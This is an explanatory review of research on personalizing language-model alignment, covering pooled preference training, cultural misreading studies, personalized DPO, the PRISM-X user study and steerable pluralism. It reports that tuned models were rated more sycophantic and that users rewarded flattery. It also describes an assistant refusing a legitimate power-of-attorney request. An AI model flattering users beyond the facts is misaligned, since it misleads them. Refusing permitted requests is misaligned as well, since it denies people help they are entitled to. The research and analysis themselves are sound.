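# Personalizing AI models to stop them misreading users, and the risk of stereotyping

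## How one assistant can misread different users

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of writing and that developers then train further on people's judgements of their answers. The same model serves people who differ in language, income, religion and family custom, and a short request often omits the facts that would show which answer a particular person needs. For example, a user might write, "My mother can no longer live alone. What should I do?" This could be a request to compare home aides, assisted living and nursing homes, including what each costs, or it could come from someone who assumes that the mother will move in and wants help setting up a bedroom on the ground floor, arranging for someone to be at home during the day, and dividing the work fairly among brothers and sisters.

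An assistant that sends the second user a price comparison of nursing homes has misread the request. Misreading a request means answering it under an interpretation or set of values that the user does not hold. The mistaken assumption can also involve income, not just family custom. *InvisibleBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI systems that support family caregivers, counts "hire respite care" (paid help that gives the carer a break) among its patterns of bias because the advice assumes a middle-class income. The same list includes "you need to set boundaries", which treats a close-knit family as a disorder.

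Personalized alignment is any method that makes a model's behaviour depend on who the user is or what the user values. Its advocates say it can stop models misreading users. Critics fear that it leads models to stereotype users, assuming they have the typical traits of their group regardless of evidence about them as individuals, and to feed users' existing views back to them. Judging either claim requires knowing where a model's default answer comes from, meaning the answer it gives when it has no information about the user beyond the request.

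### One reward for many raters

Much of the default answer comes from preference training. Raters see a prompt with two candidate answers and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from many of these choices to give each answer a score, called its reward, and developers then train the assistant to produce high-reward answers. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model usually receives the prompt and the answer but no information about the rater, so it learns from all raters' choices pooled together.

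The standard way to turn marks into rewards is the Bradley–Terry model, which ties the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B to the two rewards:

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If 60% of raters prefer a comparison of care options (A) to help with moving the mother in (B), the model fits these data when r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Although this difference is modest, a policy (the rule by which the assistant chooses its answer) that maximizes reward gives A every time, just as it would if the split were 51 to 49 or 99 to 1.

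Developers usually reduce this effect by adding a penalty for differing from the starting model. If the starting model gave A and B equally often, the odds of A over B after training are 1.5 raised to the power 1/β, where β is the weight of the penalty. The assistant then gives A 60% of the time when β = 1 and about 98% of the time when β = 0.1.

The first of these settings serves users worse, though it may seem fairer because its answers match the raters' split. If 60% of users prefer A and 40% prefer B, as the raters did, and each is satisfied only by the answer they prefer, an assistant that always gives A satisfies 60% of them. An assistant that picks A or B at random, 60 to 40, satisfies 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%, because its choice doesn't depend on who is asking. Without some information about the user, no rule for choosing between the two answers can do better than 60%. The assistant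 could put both answers into one reply, but this makes the reply longer for everyone and may leave each answer thin.

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, uses the same 60/40 split between raters who like direct answers and raters who like careful caveats, and describes the result as a model built for an "average user" who may not exist. The arithmetic suggests that when there are only two answers to choose from, the trained model instead serves users in the majority, who do exist. It serves an average user only when the candidates include a compromise answer that enough raters rank reasonably high.

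### What the pool leaves out

A rater's reasons for preferring answer A or B might include a spare room, a salary, or a belief that children owe their parents a place at home. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this hidden context, meaning information that affects the rater's judgement but never reaches the reward model. A reward model trained on pooled ratings cannot distinguish a population in which 60% of people always choose A from one in which everyone chooses A 60% of the time. If the assistant then always gives A, 40% of users in the first population get the wrong answer every time, while users in the second have little reason to complain.

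Their main theorem describes how pooled training settles such disagreements. Let p(a, b) be the probability that a randomly drawn rater chooses answer a over answer b. The Borda count of a, named after an eighteenth-century voting rule, is the average of p(a, b) over the alternatives b. The theorem shows that the Bradley–Terry reward puts answers in exactly the order of their Borda counts, assuming unlimited data, equal attention to every pair of answers, and a reward function that can take any value. In practice the match is approximate because, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out, real reward models have only a sparse sample of comparisons and must generalize across prompts.

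The Borda count matches majority rule when there are two answers, but it can override the majority when there are three or more. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a small example. Two people out of five rank red above green and green above blue, and the other three rank blue above red and red above green. Red wins seven head-to-head votes, blue six and green two. The pooled reward therefore favours red, which everyone ranks first or second, even though three of the five put blue first.

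Minorities therefore lose under this rule not only because they are few but also because a comparison records which answer a person prefers, not how much depends on it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions assistant whose customers come mostly from high-income families. Most raters would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the assistant to mention it less. If 80% of the students are well off and each lose one unit of value from a paragraph about the grant, while the other 20% each gain ten, including the paragraph produces an average gain of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units. Yet four in five raters vote against it, so the pooled reward ranks including it below leaving it out. The same may well be true of the care request, if a household that cannot pay for a nursing home loses more from the wrong answer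 than a richer one does.

The harm depends on how users disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when disagreement behaves like noise with the same distribution for every answer, the pooled reward ranks answers by their average value to people, which is often what a designer would want. When people's circumstances change the value of some answers much more than others, the pooled reward's ranking can differ from the ranking by average value. No learning method that has only anonymous comparisons can recover the average value in all cases, because quite different populations can produce identical votes. The researchers also don't treat average value as a safe ideal, because a system that follows the most intense preferences can end up serving a small group with extreme ones.

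They also tested a partial fix, a reward model that gives each answer a range of possible values instead of a single number. The range widens where raters disagree for reasons the data does not record. On a public dataset in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, the answers themselves explained 0.89 of the variation in the helpfulness data, 0.77 in the harmlessness data and only 0.53 in the two combined. The lower combined figure shows that the model had detected a conflict that was not labeled in the data. A developer can use a wide range to spot requests that divide people, like the one about the mother, but not to tell which side a given user is on.

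### Which users get the worse answers

Raters are not a fair sample of users. Gârbacea notes that preference datasets come mainly from English-speaking, Western, educated people. If the sample were fair, pooling preferences would disadvantage whoever happened to be in the minority on a given question. A default answer can also favour one group's circumstances, as *LUCid* (2026) found for questions that depend on where the user lives.

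The study closest to the care example is *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), which put ten personal dilemmas, each ending with "What should I do?", to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one, an eldest child has a job offer abroad while ageing parents need regular support. The prompts represented users from ten countries, sometimes through the language alone and sometimes through a sentence such as "I am from India." Two other language models scored the 840 answers from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), and the study compared the scores with national averages from the World Values Survey. The advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey values, with the largest gaps for Nigeria (1.85) and India (0.82). The ageing-parents dilemma was among the eight topics where the advice leaned this way.

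Those gaps should be interpreted cautiously. A survey question about obedience stands in for local views on caring for parents, and a 4 from a language-model judge may not equal a 4 on the rescaled survey. For four of the ten dilemmas, Nigeria's survey value is at or near the bottom of the scale, so almost any answer would count as too individualist. Japan, the only country where the gap ran the other way, is at the very top for the same four. The small variation in the advice is more telling. Average scores ranged from 3.5 to 4.4 for nine of the ten countries, whatever the language or the stated origin, and only answers for Indian users came near the midpoint. The study has no data on what actual users wanted, as its author acknowledges.

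The quality of a model's answers also varies with how people write. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, took real Chinese prompts for writing tasks and had a language model translate each into English at several levels of proficiency, from very poor to excellent, on five dimensions such as vocabulary and organization. They gave 5,000 of these prompts to 34 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. When a prompt scored one point higher on a single dimension, on a four-point scale, the answer scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on average, on a five-point scale. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a gain of about 0.21 points. The models rarely copied spelling and grammar mistakes into their answers, but they did reproduce thin content and weak organization.

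The effect of any one step is small, but a writer who is weak on several dimensions loses on each. Some of the loss may reflect missing information, because a prompt that scores low on "content" is vaguer. However, human checkers gave a sample of the translations 4.13 out of 5 for keeping the original meaning. When Zhou and colleagues compared pairs of prompts with closely matched meaning, better content, vocabulary and mechanics still helped, but better grammar did not. A machine wrote the disfluent English, so the results may not apply exactly to people learning the language.

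### Misreading, ignorance and refusal

A model can read a user correctly and still answer badly because it lacks the necessary knowledge. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) gives an example from tests with Korean users' questions about photographs. Models took orange bags beside a rural road for safety markers or wasp traps, but Korean drivers know them as sandbags for winter snow. When the researchers rewrote the questions to be fully explicit, the share of errors caused by gaps in cultural knowledge rose from 12.7% to 19.0% of those that remained.

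In the opposite case, a model can infer something about the user but does not use it. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) tested this in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*. They wrote conversations in which a user hints at a home country, for instance by mentioning the French shop Fnac, and then asks about a temperature, distance or price in a picture. A good answer gives the temperature in Celsius to a French user and in Fahrenheit to an American. The best model in each family named the right country about 80% of the time after one hint and almost always after two, but its choice of units improved much more slowly. Telling the models to work out the user's background before answering closed most of the gap for the larger models and less of it for the smaller ones.

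Many failures combine a misreading of the user with a gap in the model's knowledge. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) tested five models from 2024 on *taarof*, the Iranian custom of ritual politeness under which a taxi driver says "be my guest" and the passenger is expected to insist on paying. When the custom called for such a reply, the models gave one in 34% to 42% of cases, compared with 81.8% for native Persian speakers and 42.3% for people with no Iranian background. Translating the scenarios into Persian raised DeepSeek V3's rate from 36.6% to 68.6%. The model therefore had at least some relevant knowledge that it failed to use in English, though the remaining gap with native speakers may be due to ignorance. The right remedy depends on the cause, because information about the user can correct a misreading but cannot supply a fact that the model never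 learned.

A justified refusal doesn't require misreading the user. If a user asks how to get a confused mother to sign over her house without knowing what she is signing, an assistant that declines has understood the request well enough. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which values such as honesty and harmlessness set limits for everyone and personal preferences operate within them. An assistant can still misread a user when it applies these limits. A daughter with a valid power of attorney who asks how to take over her mother's bank account may be refused because the assistant mistakes her for a thief.

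### What a model can know about the user

Everything that could separate the two readings of the care request is information about the person who wrote it. A model can have four kinds:

- A stated profile, such as a line in the assistant's settings that says the user lives with three generations of family in Lagos.
- Cues in the text, such as the language of the request, its spelling, or a passing mention of "my brother's family upstairs".
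- Past conversations, including the answers that the user rated, corrected or ignored.
- Answers to questions that the assistant puts to the user.

Guan and colleagues observe that explicit statements of preference are precise but scarce, because users are reluctant to give them, cannot put them into words, or have not noticed the preference. Indirect signals are plentiful but noisy and often inconsistent. For example, someone who spent last month comparing nursing homes may have been doing it for a neighbour. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds that one person's interactions are frequently too few to learn from, so some methods borrow data from groups of users with similar preferences.

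The proposed remedies use this information differently. Individual personalization conditions the model on a person's own choices, statements or history, so the user who has often written about a shared household gets help with the move. Steering uses one model that can answer faithfully from any of several specified values, perspectives or communities, an ability known as steerable pluralism. The model then answers from the perspective that the user chooses or that a group label suggests. The third remedy is to ask a clarifying question before answering, such as "Are you thinking of having her live with you, or would you like to compare other places?"

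## The case for learning each person's own preferences

When users split 60 to 40 over two answers, an assistant with no information about them can satisfy at most 60%, while one that knew which answer each user wanted could satisfy everyone. Gârbacea describes closing this gap as a Pareto improvement, a change that makes some people better off and nobody worse off, because the minority get the answer they wanted and the majority keep theirs.

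This claim depends on how reliable the assistant's information is. Suppose it identifies each user's preference correctly 80% of the time and always acts on its guess. It then satisfies 80% of users, which is more than the default answer does. But the share satisfied falls from 100% to 80% among users in the majority, while rising from zero to 80% among those in the minority. Personalization can therefore bring a large average gain without being a Pareto improvement. If the guesses are right less than 60% of the time, the assistant would do better to give everyone the majority's answer.

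The gap grows with the number of ways people differ. Gârbacea points out that a user can be in the minority on formality, level of detail and communication style at once. If 60% of users hold the majority preference on each of these, and the three are independent, only about 22% (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6) are in the majority on all three. With ten such preferences, the share falls to 0.6%. Real preferences are correlated, so the true figures would be higher, but the arithmetic gives some support to Gârbacea's point about the average user, since few people are in the majority on every preference.

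Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, add an argument about who is best placed to judge an answer. Developers have typically relied on feedback from fewer than 100 people, an arrangement that the paper calls the "tyranny of the crowdworker". When the feedback comes from users, the person judging the answer is the one who wrote the request and will use the result. The paper defines personalized alignment in terms of the probabilities that a language model computes. A standard model gives each possible next word a probability based on the words before it, p(w_t | w_<t). A personalized model also conditions on the user, U_i:

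p(w_t | w_<t, U_i)

Kirk and colleagues distinguish two things that U_i can supply: preferences about communication, such as length, tone and complexity, and knowledge about the person, such as a medical history or a budget. The request about the mother who can no longer live alone calls for both, since a user may want brief answers and also have a spare room on the ground floor.

Some of the burden of personalization falls on the users it is meant to help. People whom the default model serves badly have the most to correct, so they may have to do more work to teach it. Kirk and colleagues compare this work to unpaid labour for the company that owns the model. They also allow that a personalized model may satisfy a short-term preference rather than give people what they would endorse on reflection.

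Gârbacea answers several practical objections. Storing a separate model for each of a billion users would be far too expensive, but a developer can store a small set of extra parameters for each user, and existing software can serve thousands of these sets from a single graphics processor. Gârbacea answers the objection that preferences are too unstable to learn from by arguing that some, such as communication style, change slowly, while others, such as how much detail a person wants, should depend on the situation. Gârbacea also disputes the claim that current models are good enough, arguing that satisfied users have never seen a personalized one.

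### Personalizing within shared limits

Neither paper proposes that a model adapt to everything a user might ask for. Kirk and colleagues propose three layers of control. The law sets the outermost limits, so that no user can personalize a model to produce child abuse material or incitement to genocide. Within the law, developers set their own limits according to their ethics, community norms or commercial interests. One company might let a model take on far-left or far-right values, while another permits only centrist positions. Users decide the rest, such as the reading level, the style and what the assistant remembers.

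Gârbacea's bounded personalization sorts behaviours, rather than decision-makers, by how far a model may personalize them. A model may personalize style, tone, length, format and technical level because these mainly affect the user. It must keep factual accuracy, safety-critical information and anything that could harm other people the same for everyone. Value-laden topics, emotionally charged situations and conversations with vulnerable people fall in between, and a model may adapt in these cases only with safeguards, including the user's right to see, correct and delete what it has learned.

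The care request shows how hard these lines are to draw. A user's values shouldn't change what the assistant says about the warning signs that a person with dementia is unsafe alone, and the user can decide how long the answer should be. But whether the advice starts by assuming the mother will move in depends on values, and it also affects the mother and the siblings who will share the work. Asking whether a behaviour mainly affects the user gives no clear answer here, or for much other family advice.

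Shared limits also bring back part of the problem that personalization was supposed to solve. Gârbacea cites Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no method of combining people's rankings into a collective one can meet a short list of reasonable conditions all at once. Gârbacea concedes that the theorem's formal conditions don't carry over directly to reward models, but concludes that no way of pooling different preferences is neutral between values. The same is true when a society decides what nobody may personalize. Gârbacea would settle this through open deliberation and decisions that people can contest, whereas Kirk and colleagues leave a good deal to each developer. Under either approach, personalization leaves fewer questions that need a single answer for everyone, but those questions are among the most disputed.

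### How personalized DPO works

An early taxonomy of these benefits and risks, *Personalisation within bounds* (2023), left open how a developer could make a model learn from each user at the scale of a product like ChatGPT. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, proposed one way. Their method extends direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains an assistant on raters' choices without a separate reward model. DPO treats the change in an answer's probability since the start of training as the answer's reward:

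r(y) = β log(π(y) / π₀(y))

Here π(y) is the probability that the trained model gives answer y, π₀(y) is the probability under the starting model, and β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from that model. The full expression has one more term, which cancels in comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. Training adjusts the model so that preferred answers have a higher reward than rejected ones. Ordinary DPO pools all raters' choices, so it favours the majority, as a pooled reward model does.

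Personalized DPO, or P-DPO, keeps a record of who made each choice and gives every user an embedding, a block of numbers that stands for that user's preferences. The system places this block in front of the prompt, and the model processes it as it would process words. In the version that researchers later tested on people, the block takes up the space of ten tokens, the word fragments in which a language model reads text. The embedding of user i is a weighted sum:

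e_i = w_i1 v_1 + w_i2 v_2 + … + w_iK v_K

All users share the vectors v_1 to v_K, but each user i has their own weights, w_i1 to w_iK. Suppose that K is 2, that v_1 moves answers towards comparing care options, and that v_2 moves them towards arrangements within the family. A user with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would mostly get the comparison, and a user with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 would mostly get help with the move. In a real model, though, the vectors have no labels. This makes it hard to meet Gârbacea's demand that users be able to inspect and correct what a system has learned about them, because a person who sees a weight of 0.9 cannot tell whether it is wrong.

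Training adjusts the weights, the shared bank and the language model together. For a comparison in which user i preferred answer A to answer B, the method minimizes this loss:

L = −α log σ(r_i(A) − r_i(B)) − (1 − α) log σ(r_0(A) − r_0(B))

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns a difference in reward into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The first term uses rewards computed with the user's own embedding, r_i, so it trains the model on that person's choices. The second uses a generic embedding, e_0, shared by all users. α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms, and Li and colleagues used 0.5 in their first two experiments.

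If 60% of users always choose A and 40% always choose B, fitting the second term perfectly gives A a lead of 0.41, the same as pooled training did. The first term raises A for some users and B for others. A new user gets the generic embedding, and so an answer close to the ordinary default, until the developer has some of that person's choices to learn from.

Each user's embedding is thus a mixture of vectors shaped by many people's choices. When one user's comparison changes a vector in the bank, it also changes the embedding of every other user who gives that vector some weight. If K is 10, a user has ten weights of their own and shares everything else. Li and colleagues call this a low-rank approximation, meaning that a few shared vectors replace a separate description of each person. In the extreme case where each user has a weight of 1 on one vector and 0 on the rest, users fall into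 clusters whose members all have the same embedding.

P-DPO therefore uses data from similar people, as recommender systems do. Kirk and colleagues warned in their 2024 paper that this can amount to profiling without consent. P-DPO measures similarity by how people chose between answers, so it needs no information about nationality or age, and a person's choices can set them apart from others of the same background. But the bank may have no vector to express a preference that hardly anyone else shares.

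Li and colleagues also tried a version without the bank, in which each user's embedding is the generic one plus an offset of their own. They ran a controlled test with ten raters of summaries of Reddit posts, setting seven to always prefer the longer summary and three the shorter. With the generic embedding, the trained model wrote summaries about as long as those from ordinary DPO. It wrote long summaries for the majority and nothing at all for the other three. Li and colleagues count this as a success, because under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward for a person who always picks the shorter text keeps rising as the text shrinks, so an empty summary scores highest. The result is impressive as a mathematical check, since the training data contained no empty summaries. But a reader who likes brevity still wants a summary, so the test also shows that a method can correctly learn a pattern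 in someone's choices and then follow it much further than they would want.

### Testing personalization on the people it was built for

Published tests of individual personalization have often not involved the users themselves. Gârbacea cites gains of 15–30% on LaMP, a benchmark for personalized text generation. LaMP uses material such as texts that users have written, and Li and colleagues note that it isn't directly applicable to methods that learn from choices between answers. In their own most realistic test, GPT-4o simulated 20 real people and compared answers to 76 prompts. The versions of P-DPO won against ordinary DPO in 62% to 66% of cases, with ties counted as wins for both sides.

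Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, asked the people themselves. They started from PRISM, a dataset for which 1,500 participants from 75 countries had described their values, written down how they wanted an AI system to behave, and rated answers from 21 models in 2023. In September 2025, 530 of these participants, born in 52 countries, came back to compare four models:

- a generic model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with 8 billion parameters;
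- the same model after ordinary DPO on all PRISM participants' choices pooled together;
- the same model after P-DPO, using each participant's own embedding;
- a Llama model with a profile of the participant in its prompt.

The fourth model was the 8B model for some participants and a 70B model for others. The profile contained either demographic facts alone or those facts plus a summary of the person's preferences, which GPT-4o had written from their PRISM data.

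Participants didn't know which model was which. In each of four rounds, they wrote an opening prompt, saw an answer from every model and picked their favourite. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated them from 0 to 100, and said how much they would pay for a weekly subscription. One round had no set topic, one was about their values, and one was about a controversial subject. The last was about emotional wellbeing, which the PRISM data hadn't covered.

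| Model | Favourite after one answer | Odds of being ranked first after the conversation, relative to generic | Rating, relative to generic | Weekly price, relative to generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized tuning | 31.8% | 1.7 | +5.78 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled diverse tuning | 28.5% | 1.6 | +4.33 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Profile in the prompt | 17.7% | 0.8 | −3.61 | −$0.22 |

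Both tuned models clearly beat the generic one on all these measures, and the advantage held for the new subject. The personalized model's lead over the pooled one was much smaller. Its average rating was 1.46 points higher, a statistically significant difference, but the two models' rankings did not differ significantly. The differences in first choices and price fell just short of significance after a correction for multiple comparisons. Pooled tuning alone achieved about three quarters of the personalized model's rating gain over the generic model.

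Putting the user's profile in the prompt did worse than no personalization. Models given only demographic facts received an average rating of 52, compared with 59 for those given the fuller profile and 65 for the P-DPO model, although Kirk and colleagues treat the prompted versions as a single model in most of their analysis. They caution that they did not optimize their prompts and that the method probably works better with the strongest models. Companies mostly personalize their assistants this way, through custom instructions and memory, but given these caveats, the result is weak evidence of how well those products do.

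### Longer and more flattering answers

People often prefer longer answers, and the tuned models gave longer ones. Opening answers averaged 262 characters from the prompted models, 306 from the generic model and 355 from the two tuned models. Each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.57. At that rate, the tuned models' 49 extra characters over the generic model would alone multiply their odds by about 1.25. The observed factors were 1.31 for pooled tuning and 1.46 for personalized tuning. For the prompted models, the same calculation gives 0.82, close to the observed 0.80.

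When Kirk and colleagues controlled for length, pooled tuning lost much of its advantage over the generic model, but personalized tuning kept a significant advantage. Length better explains the poor results of prompting than the difference between the two tuned models, whose opening answers were equally long on average.

The tuned models also scored higher on sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user more than the facts or arguments warrant. GPT-5.4 graded every conversation on four traits from 1 to 10. It scored the tuned models 0.50 points higher on sycophancy, 0.63 higher on behaving like a friend instead of a tool, and 0.46 higher on giving specific answers. With length held constant, participants' ratings were 4.88 points higher for each additional point of specificity, 2.25 higher for sycophancy, and 1.11 higher for friend-like behaviour.

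Multiplying these figures gives a rough idea of what the participants were rewarding. The increase in specificity corresponds to about 2.2 rating points, and the increases in sycophancy and friend-like behaviour together correspond to about 1.8. These are correlations, so they don't show what caused the ratings, but much of what tuning added may be behaviour that users enjoy in a short session and that serves them less well over months. The trait comparison groups the two tuned models together, so it gives no reason to blame the individual embeddings in particular, since pooled training also rewards what people like at first.

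### What simulated users miss

Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, using the person's demographics and their own descriptions of their values and wishes. The simulated users ranked the models in the same overall order as the human participants when they held their own conversations. But when they judged transcripts of the human conversations, they ranked pooled tuning above personalized tuning. This reversed the participants' result on the comparison that matters most for individual personalization.

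The simulator predicted individual people's preferences poorly. It picked the person's favourite model 40.1% of the time when given the real transcripts and 32.3% when it held the conversations itself, compared with 25% for guessing. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite in 68.8% of rounds. People asked twice about the same four conversations thus named a different favourite nearly a third of the time, so a model that learns from their choices will also learn some of that noise.

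The simulated users also behaved unlike the people they represented. They chose stock policy debates such as universal basic income over subjects that real users raised, such as abortion and immigration. In their own conversations, they ranked the model shown first as best 44.9% of the time and the model shown last as best 7.2% of the time. They flattered the assistant far more than real users did, and when they did, the assistant became less sycophantic in its next reply. With real users, flattery from either side led to slightly more from the other.

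These failures weaken Li and colleagues' case for P-DPO, which used GPT-4o as the judge. Among PRISM-X participants who picked one of the two tuned models as their favourite opening answer, about 53% picked the personalized one, compared with 62% to 66% in the earlier test. The experiments also differ in other ways, including the base model and the number of options, so the simulator may not explain the whole difference. But a judge that identifies an individual's favourite less than half the time is a poor measure of how well a model fits individuals.

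### Why the individual gain was small

The small gain might mean that people differ less in what they want from an assistant than Gârbacea's argument suggests. Nearly everyone prefers a specific answer to a vague one, and a model can learn this from pooled choices. Kirk and colleagues had reason to expect that training a model on people with contradictory preferences would make it worse for each of them, but they found no such effect.

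Pooled training can also adapt to individuals indirectly. People with different preferences tend to ask about different things, so a model can learn which answers please people who ask a certain kind of question. For example, someone who asks how to divide a parent's care among four siblings has already revealed a good deal about their situation. Kirk and colleagues suggest that most participants may have returned to the subjects they had raised in 2023. If they did, the pooled model was already partly personalized through the prompt. In that case, embeddings should help most when two people write the same words but mean different things, which is the situation that causes misreading.

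PRISM contains only about five conversations and 46 ratings for each participant, mostly of answers that the researchers had asked the models to keep under 50 words. More data would presumably help, but users also care what kind of data is used. Kirk and colleagues asked participants how acceptable they found six ways of personalizing a model. Active methods, in which people rate answers or state their preferences, scored 74.2 out of 100, while passive methods, in which the system draws inferences without asking, scored 52.5. Participants found inferences from psychological traits or bodily responses least acceptable. They placed chat history in the middle because they found it useful but felt it reduced their autonomy. The most acceptable data thus take users the most effort to provide, so a developer who wants many examples per person will be tempted to use less acceptable kinds.

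The age of the data is probably a minor part of the explanation. When shown what they had written in 2023 about how an AI system should behave, 92% of participants agreed that it still represented their preferences. However, this is better evidence about their general wishes than about their particular choices. The share who used language models every day rose from 5.3% to 32.3% between the two studies, and people with more experience may judge the same answer differently.

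The effect of model size is harder to judge. An 8B model is small by current standards, and a larger one might turn an embedding into finer differences between answers. It might also infer more from the prompt alone, which would leave less for the embedding to add. Miao and colleagues found that larger models made better use of cultural hints when told to think about them first. This supports the second possibility a little, but neither experiment tested it directly.

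The comparison also leaves some doubt about whether the individual embeddings caused even the 1.46-point gain. Personalized tuning uses individual data, but it also differs from pooled tuning in its training loss and its ten extra tokens. A stricter test would use the same P-DPO model but show some participants answers generated with another person's embedding or the generic one. If they liked those answers as much as other participants liked answers generated with their own embeddings, the gain would have come from the training method.

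An average can also hide a large benefit for a few people. A mean gain of 1.46 points could arise if everyone gained that much, or if one user in ten gained 14.6 points and the rest gained nothing. If the case for minorities is right, we would expect the second pattern, but the PRISM-X sample is not well suited to finding it. Nearly half the participants lived in the United Kingdom or the United States, and about 60% had a university degree. None reported living in Nigeria or India, where Jeripity Venkata found the largest gaps between models' advice and national survey values. Participants also judged which answers they liked, and nobody recorded whether a model had misunderstood them.

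## The case for steering a model to a community's values

A method that learns from a person's choices, such as P-DPO, cannot help until that person has made some. But a user whose family expects ageing parents to move in with a child could tell the assistant so, or use one that their community has already set up to assume this. Both options require a model that can answer from a perspective other than its default.

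*Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), a roadmap for building AI systems that serve people with different values, defines this ability relative to a set of attributes, which may be values, schools of thought or groups with a shared culture. A model is steerably pluralistic with respect to that set if, when steered to any attribute in it, the model answers a request in a way that faithfully reflects the attribute, meaning that the answer is consistent with the attribute or follows from it. Because the definition depends on the set, a model might steer well between Christian denominations but badly between Hindu traditions.

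The roadmap also defines two other forms of pluralism. Overton pluralism, named after the range of policies the public finds acceptable at a given time, means giving all the reasonable answers to a request. Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a chosen population would. If a user asked about the mother who can no longer live alone, an Overton-pluralistic model would describe home aides, nursing homes and moving in together. If 40% of the population favoured moving in together, a distributionally pluralistic model would recommend it 40% of the time, whoever asked. A steerable model would help with the move if given the information that the user's family lives that way.

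Overton pluralism suits a user who is undecided and doesn't mind a longer answer. Distributional pluralism suits a researcher who wants to simulate a survey, but it works poorly for advising one person, because matching the population's split satisfies fewer users than always giving the majority's answer. Steering is the only one of the three that uses information about what the individual user wants.

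### Why start from a community

A few sentences about a community's values can serve every member from the first request, which learning from individuals cannot do. They also suit values that people interpret together. Unlike a preference for short answers, what counts as treating a parent with respect, or how siblings should divide costs, depends on rules that relatives and neighbours also apply and that the user may have to answer to. The Iranian custom of *taarof* is one such shared convention. An assistant needs to know it, and one person's ratings would be an indirect way to learn it.

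A community can also read and correct a written specification, which nobody can do with a P-DPO embedding. The community doesn't have to write it from scratch. *Group Preference Alignment* (Mondal, Stokes and colleagues, 2025) uses real conversation logs to find the preferences on which user groups differ most, and turns them into readable rubrics. The rubrics then guide the model through its prompt or further training. In the paper's experiments, the resulting answers matched users' preferences better than those of baseline methods.

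These arguments apply to communities in a fairly narrow sense. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, point out that a community may share practices and norms its members have chosen, while a demographic label identifies a population without indicating what any member believes. Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, gives some evidence that the difference matters. He inferred a short description of each rater's values from their earlier judgements and used these to group the raters. The groups predicted judgements far better than demographic groups of the same size. However, this method again requires some user history, because a new user has no earlier judgements to place them in a group.

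### Stating the perspective in the prompt

The simplest way to steer a model is to describe the community's perspective in the instructions it receives before the request. The community might write that adult children expect to house ageing parents, that siblings share the cost, and that an adviser should present outside care as a supplement. This requires no training, and the community can change the text in minutes. A bare label such as "answer for an Indian user" is weaker because the model must fill in the rest from its own associations.

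The system in *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to score each candidate answer from 0 to 1 on several attributes, guided by five similar scored examples. A fixed rule then picks the candidate whose scores are closest to a target. Suppose a family sets family duty at 0.9 and personal freedom at 0.4. If the nursing-home comparison scores 0.3 and 0.8, it is √(0.6² + 0.4²), or about 0.72, from the target. A plan for the move that scores 0.8 and 0.3 is only about 0.14 away, so the system picks the plan. Users can inspect the scores and the stated reasons for them, but the method can only choose among the answers it is given.

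### Learning a group's preferences from a few examples

A community may find it easier to answer questions than to write down its values. Group Preference Optimization (GPO), which Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Group Preference Optimization*, introduced, leaves the language model unchanged and adds a smaller model that predicts how a group would judge an answer. It works as follows:

1. The language model converts each survey question, paired with one of its possible answers, into a list of numbers, x. The group's score for that answer, y, is the share of its members who chose it.
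2. Training picks a group at random, shows the smaller model the scores for m of its n question-and-answer pairs, and hides the others.
3. The smaller model learns to predict the hidden scores from the visible ones.
4. Training repeats this with other groups and other values of m.

The quantity that training maximizes is the average, over groups and values of m, of

Σ log p(y_i | x_1, …, x_n, y_1, …, y_m), summed over i = m + 1, …, n

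Because the groups keep changing, the smaller model learns to infer a group's preferences from a few examples. A developer can then give it examples from a new group and use its predictions to choose between drafts or to train the assistant. For instance, an association of carers could survey its members on family duty and use the model to predict how they would rate a comparison of nursing homes.

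Zhao and colleagues tested GPO on 22 American demographic groups and 14 countries, giving it 15 or 20 examples from groups that were not in its training data. Its predicted opinions matched the survey results 7.1% better than the next best method for the American groups and 8.4% better for the countries. When the researchers put such examples directly into the language model's prompt, the match was worse than with no examples. They suspect that the format was too unlike the models' training data. The models date from 2023, so newer ones may do better. The tests used multiple-choice surveys in English, so they show that GPO can predict opinions, but not whether it improves advice.

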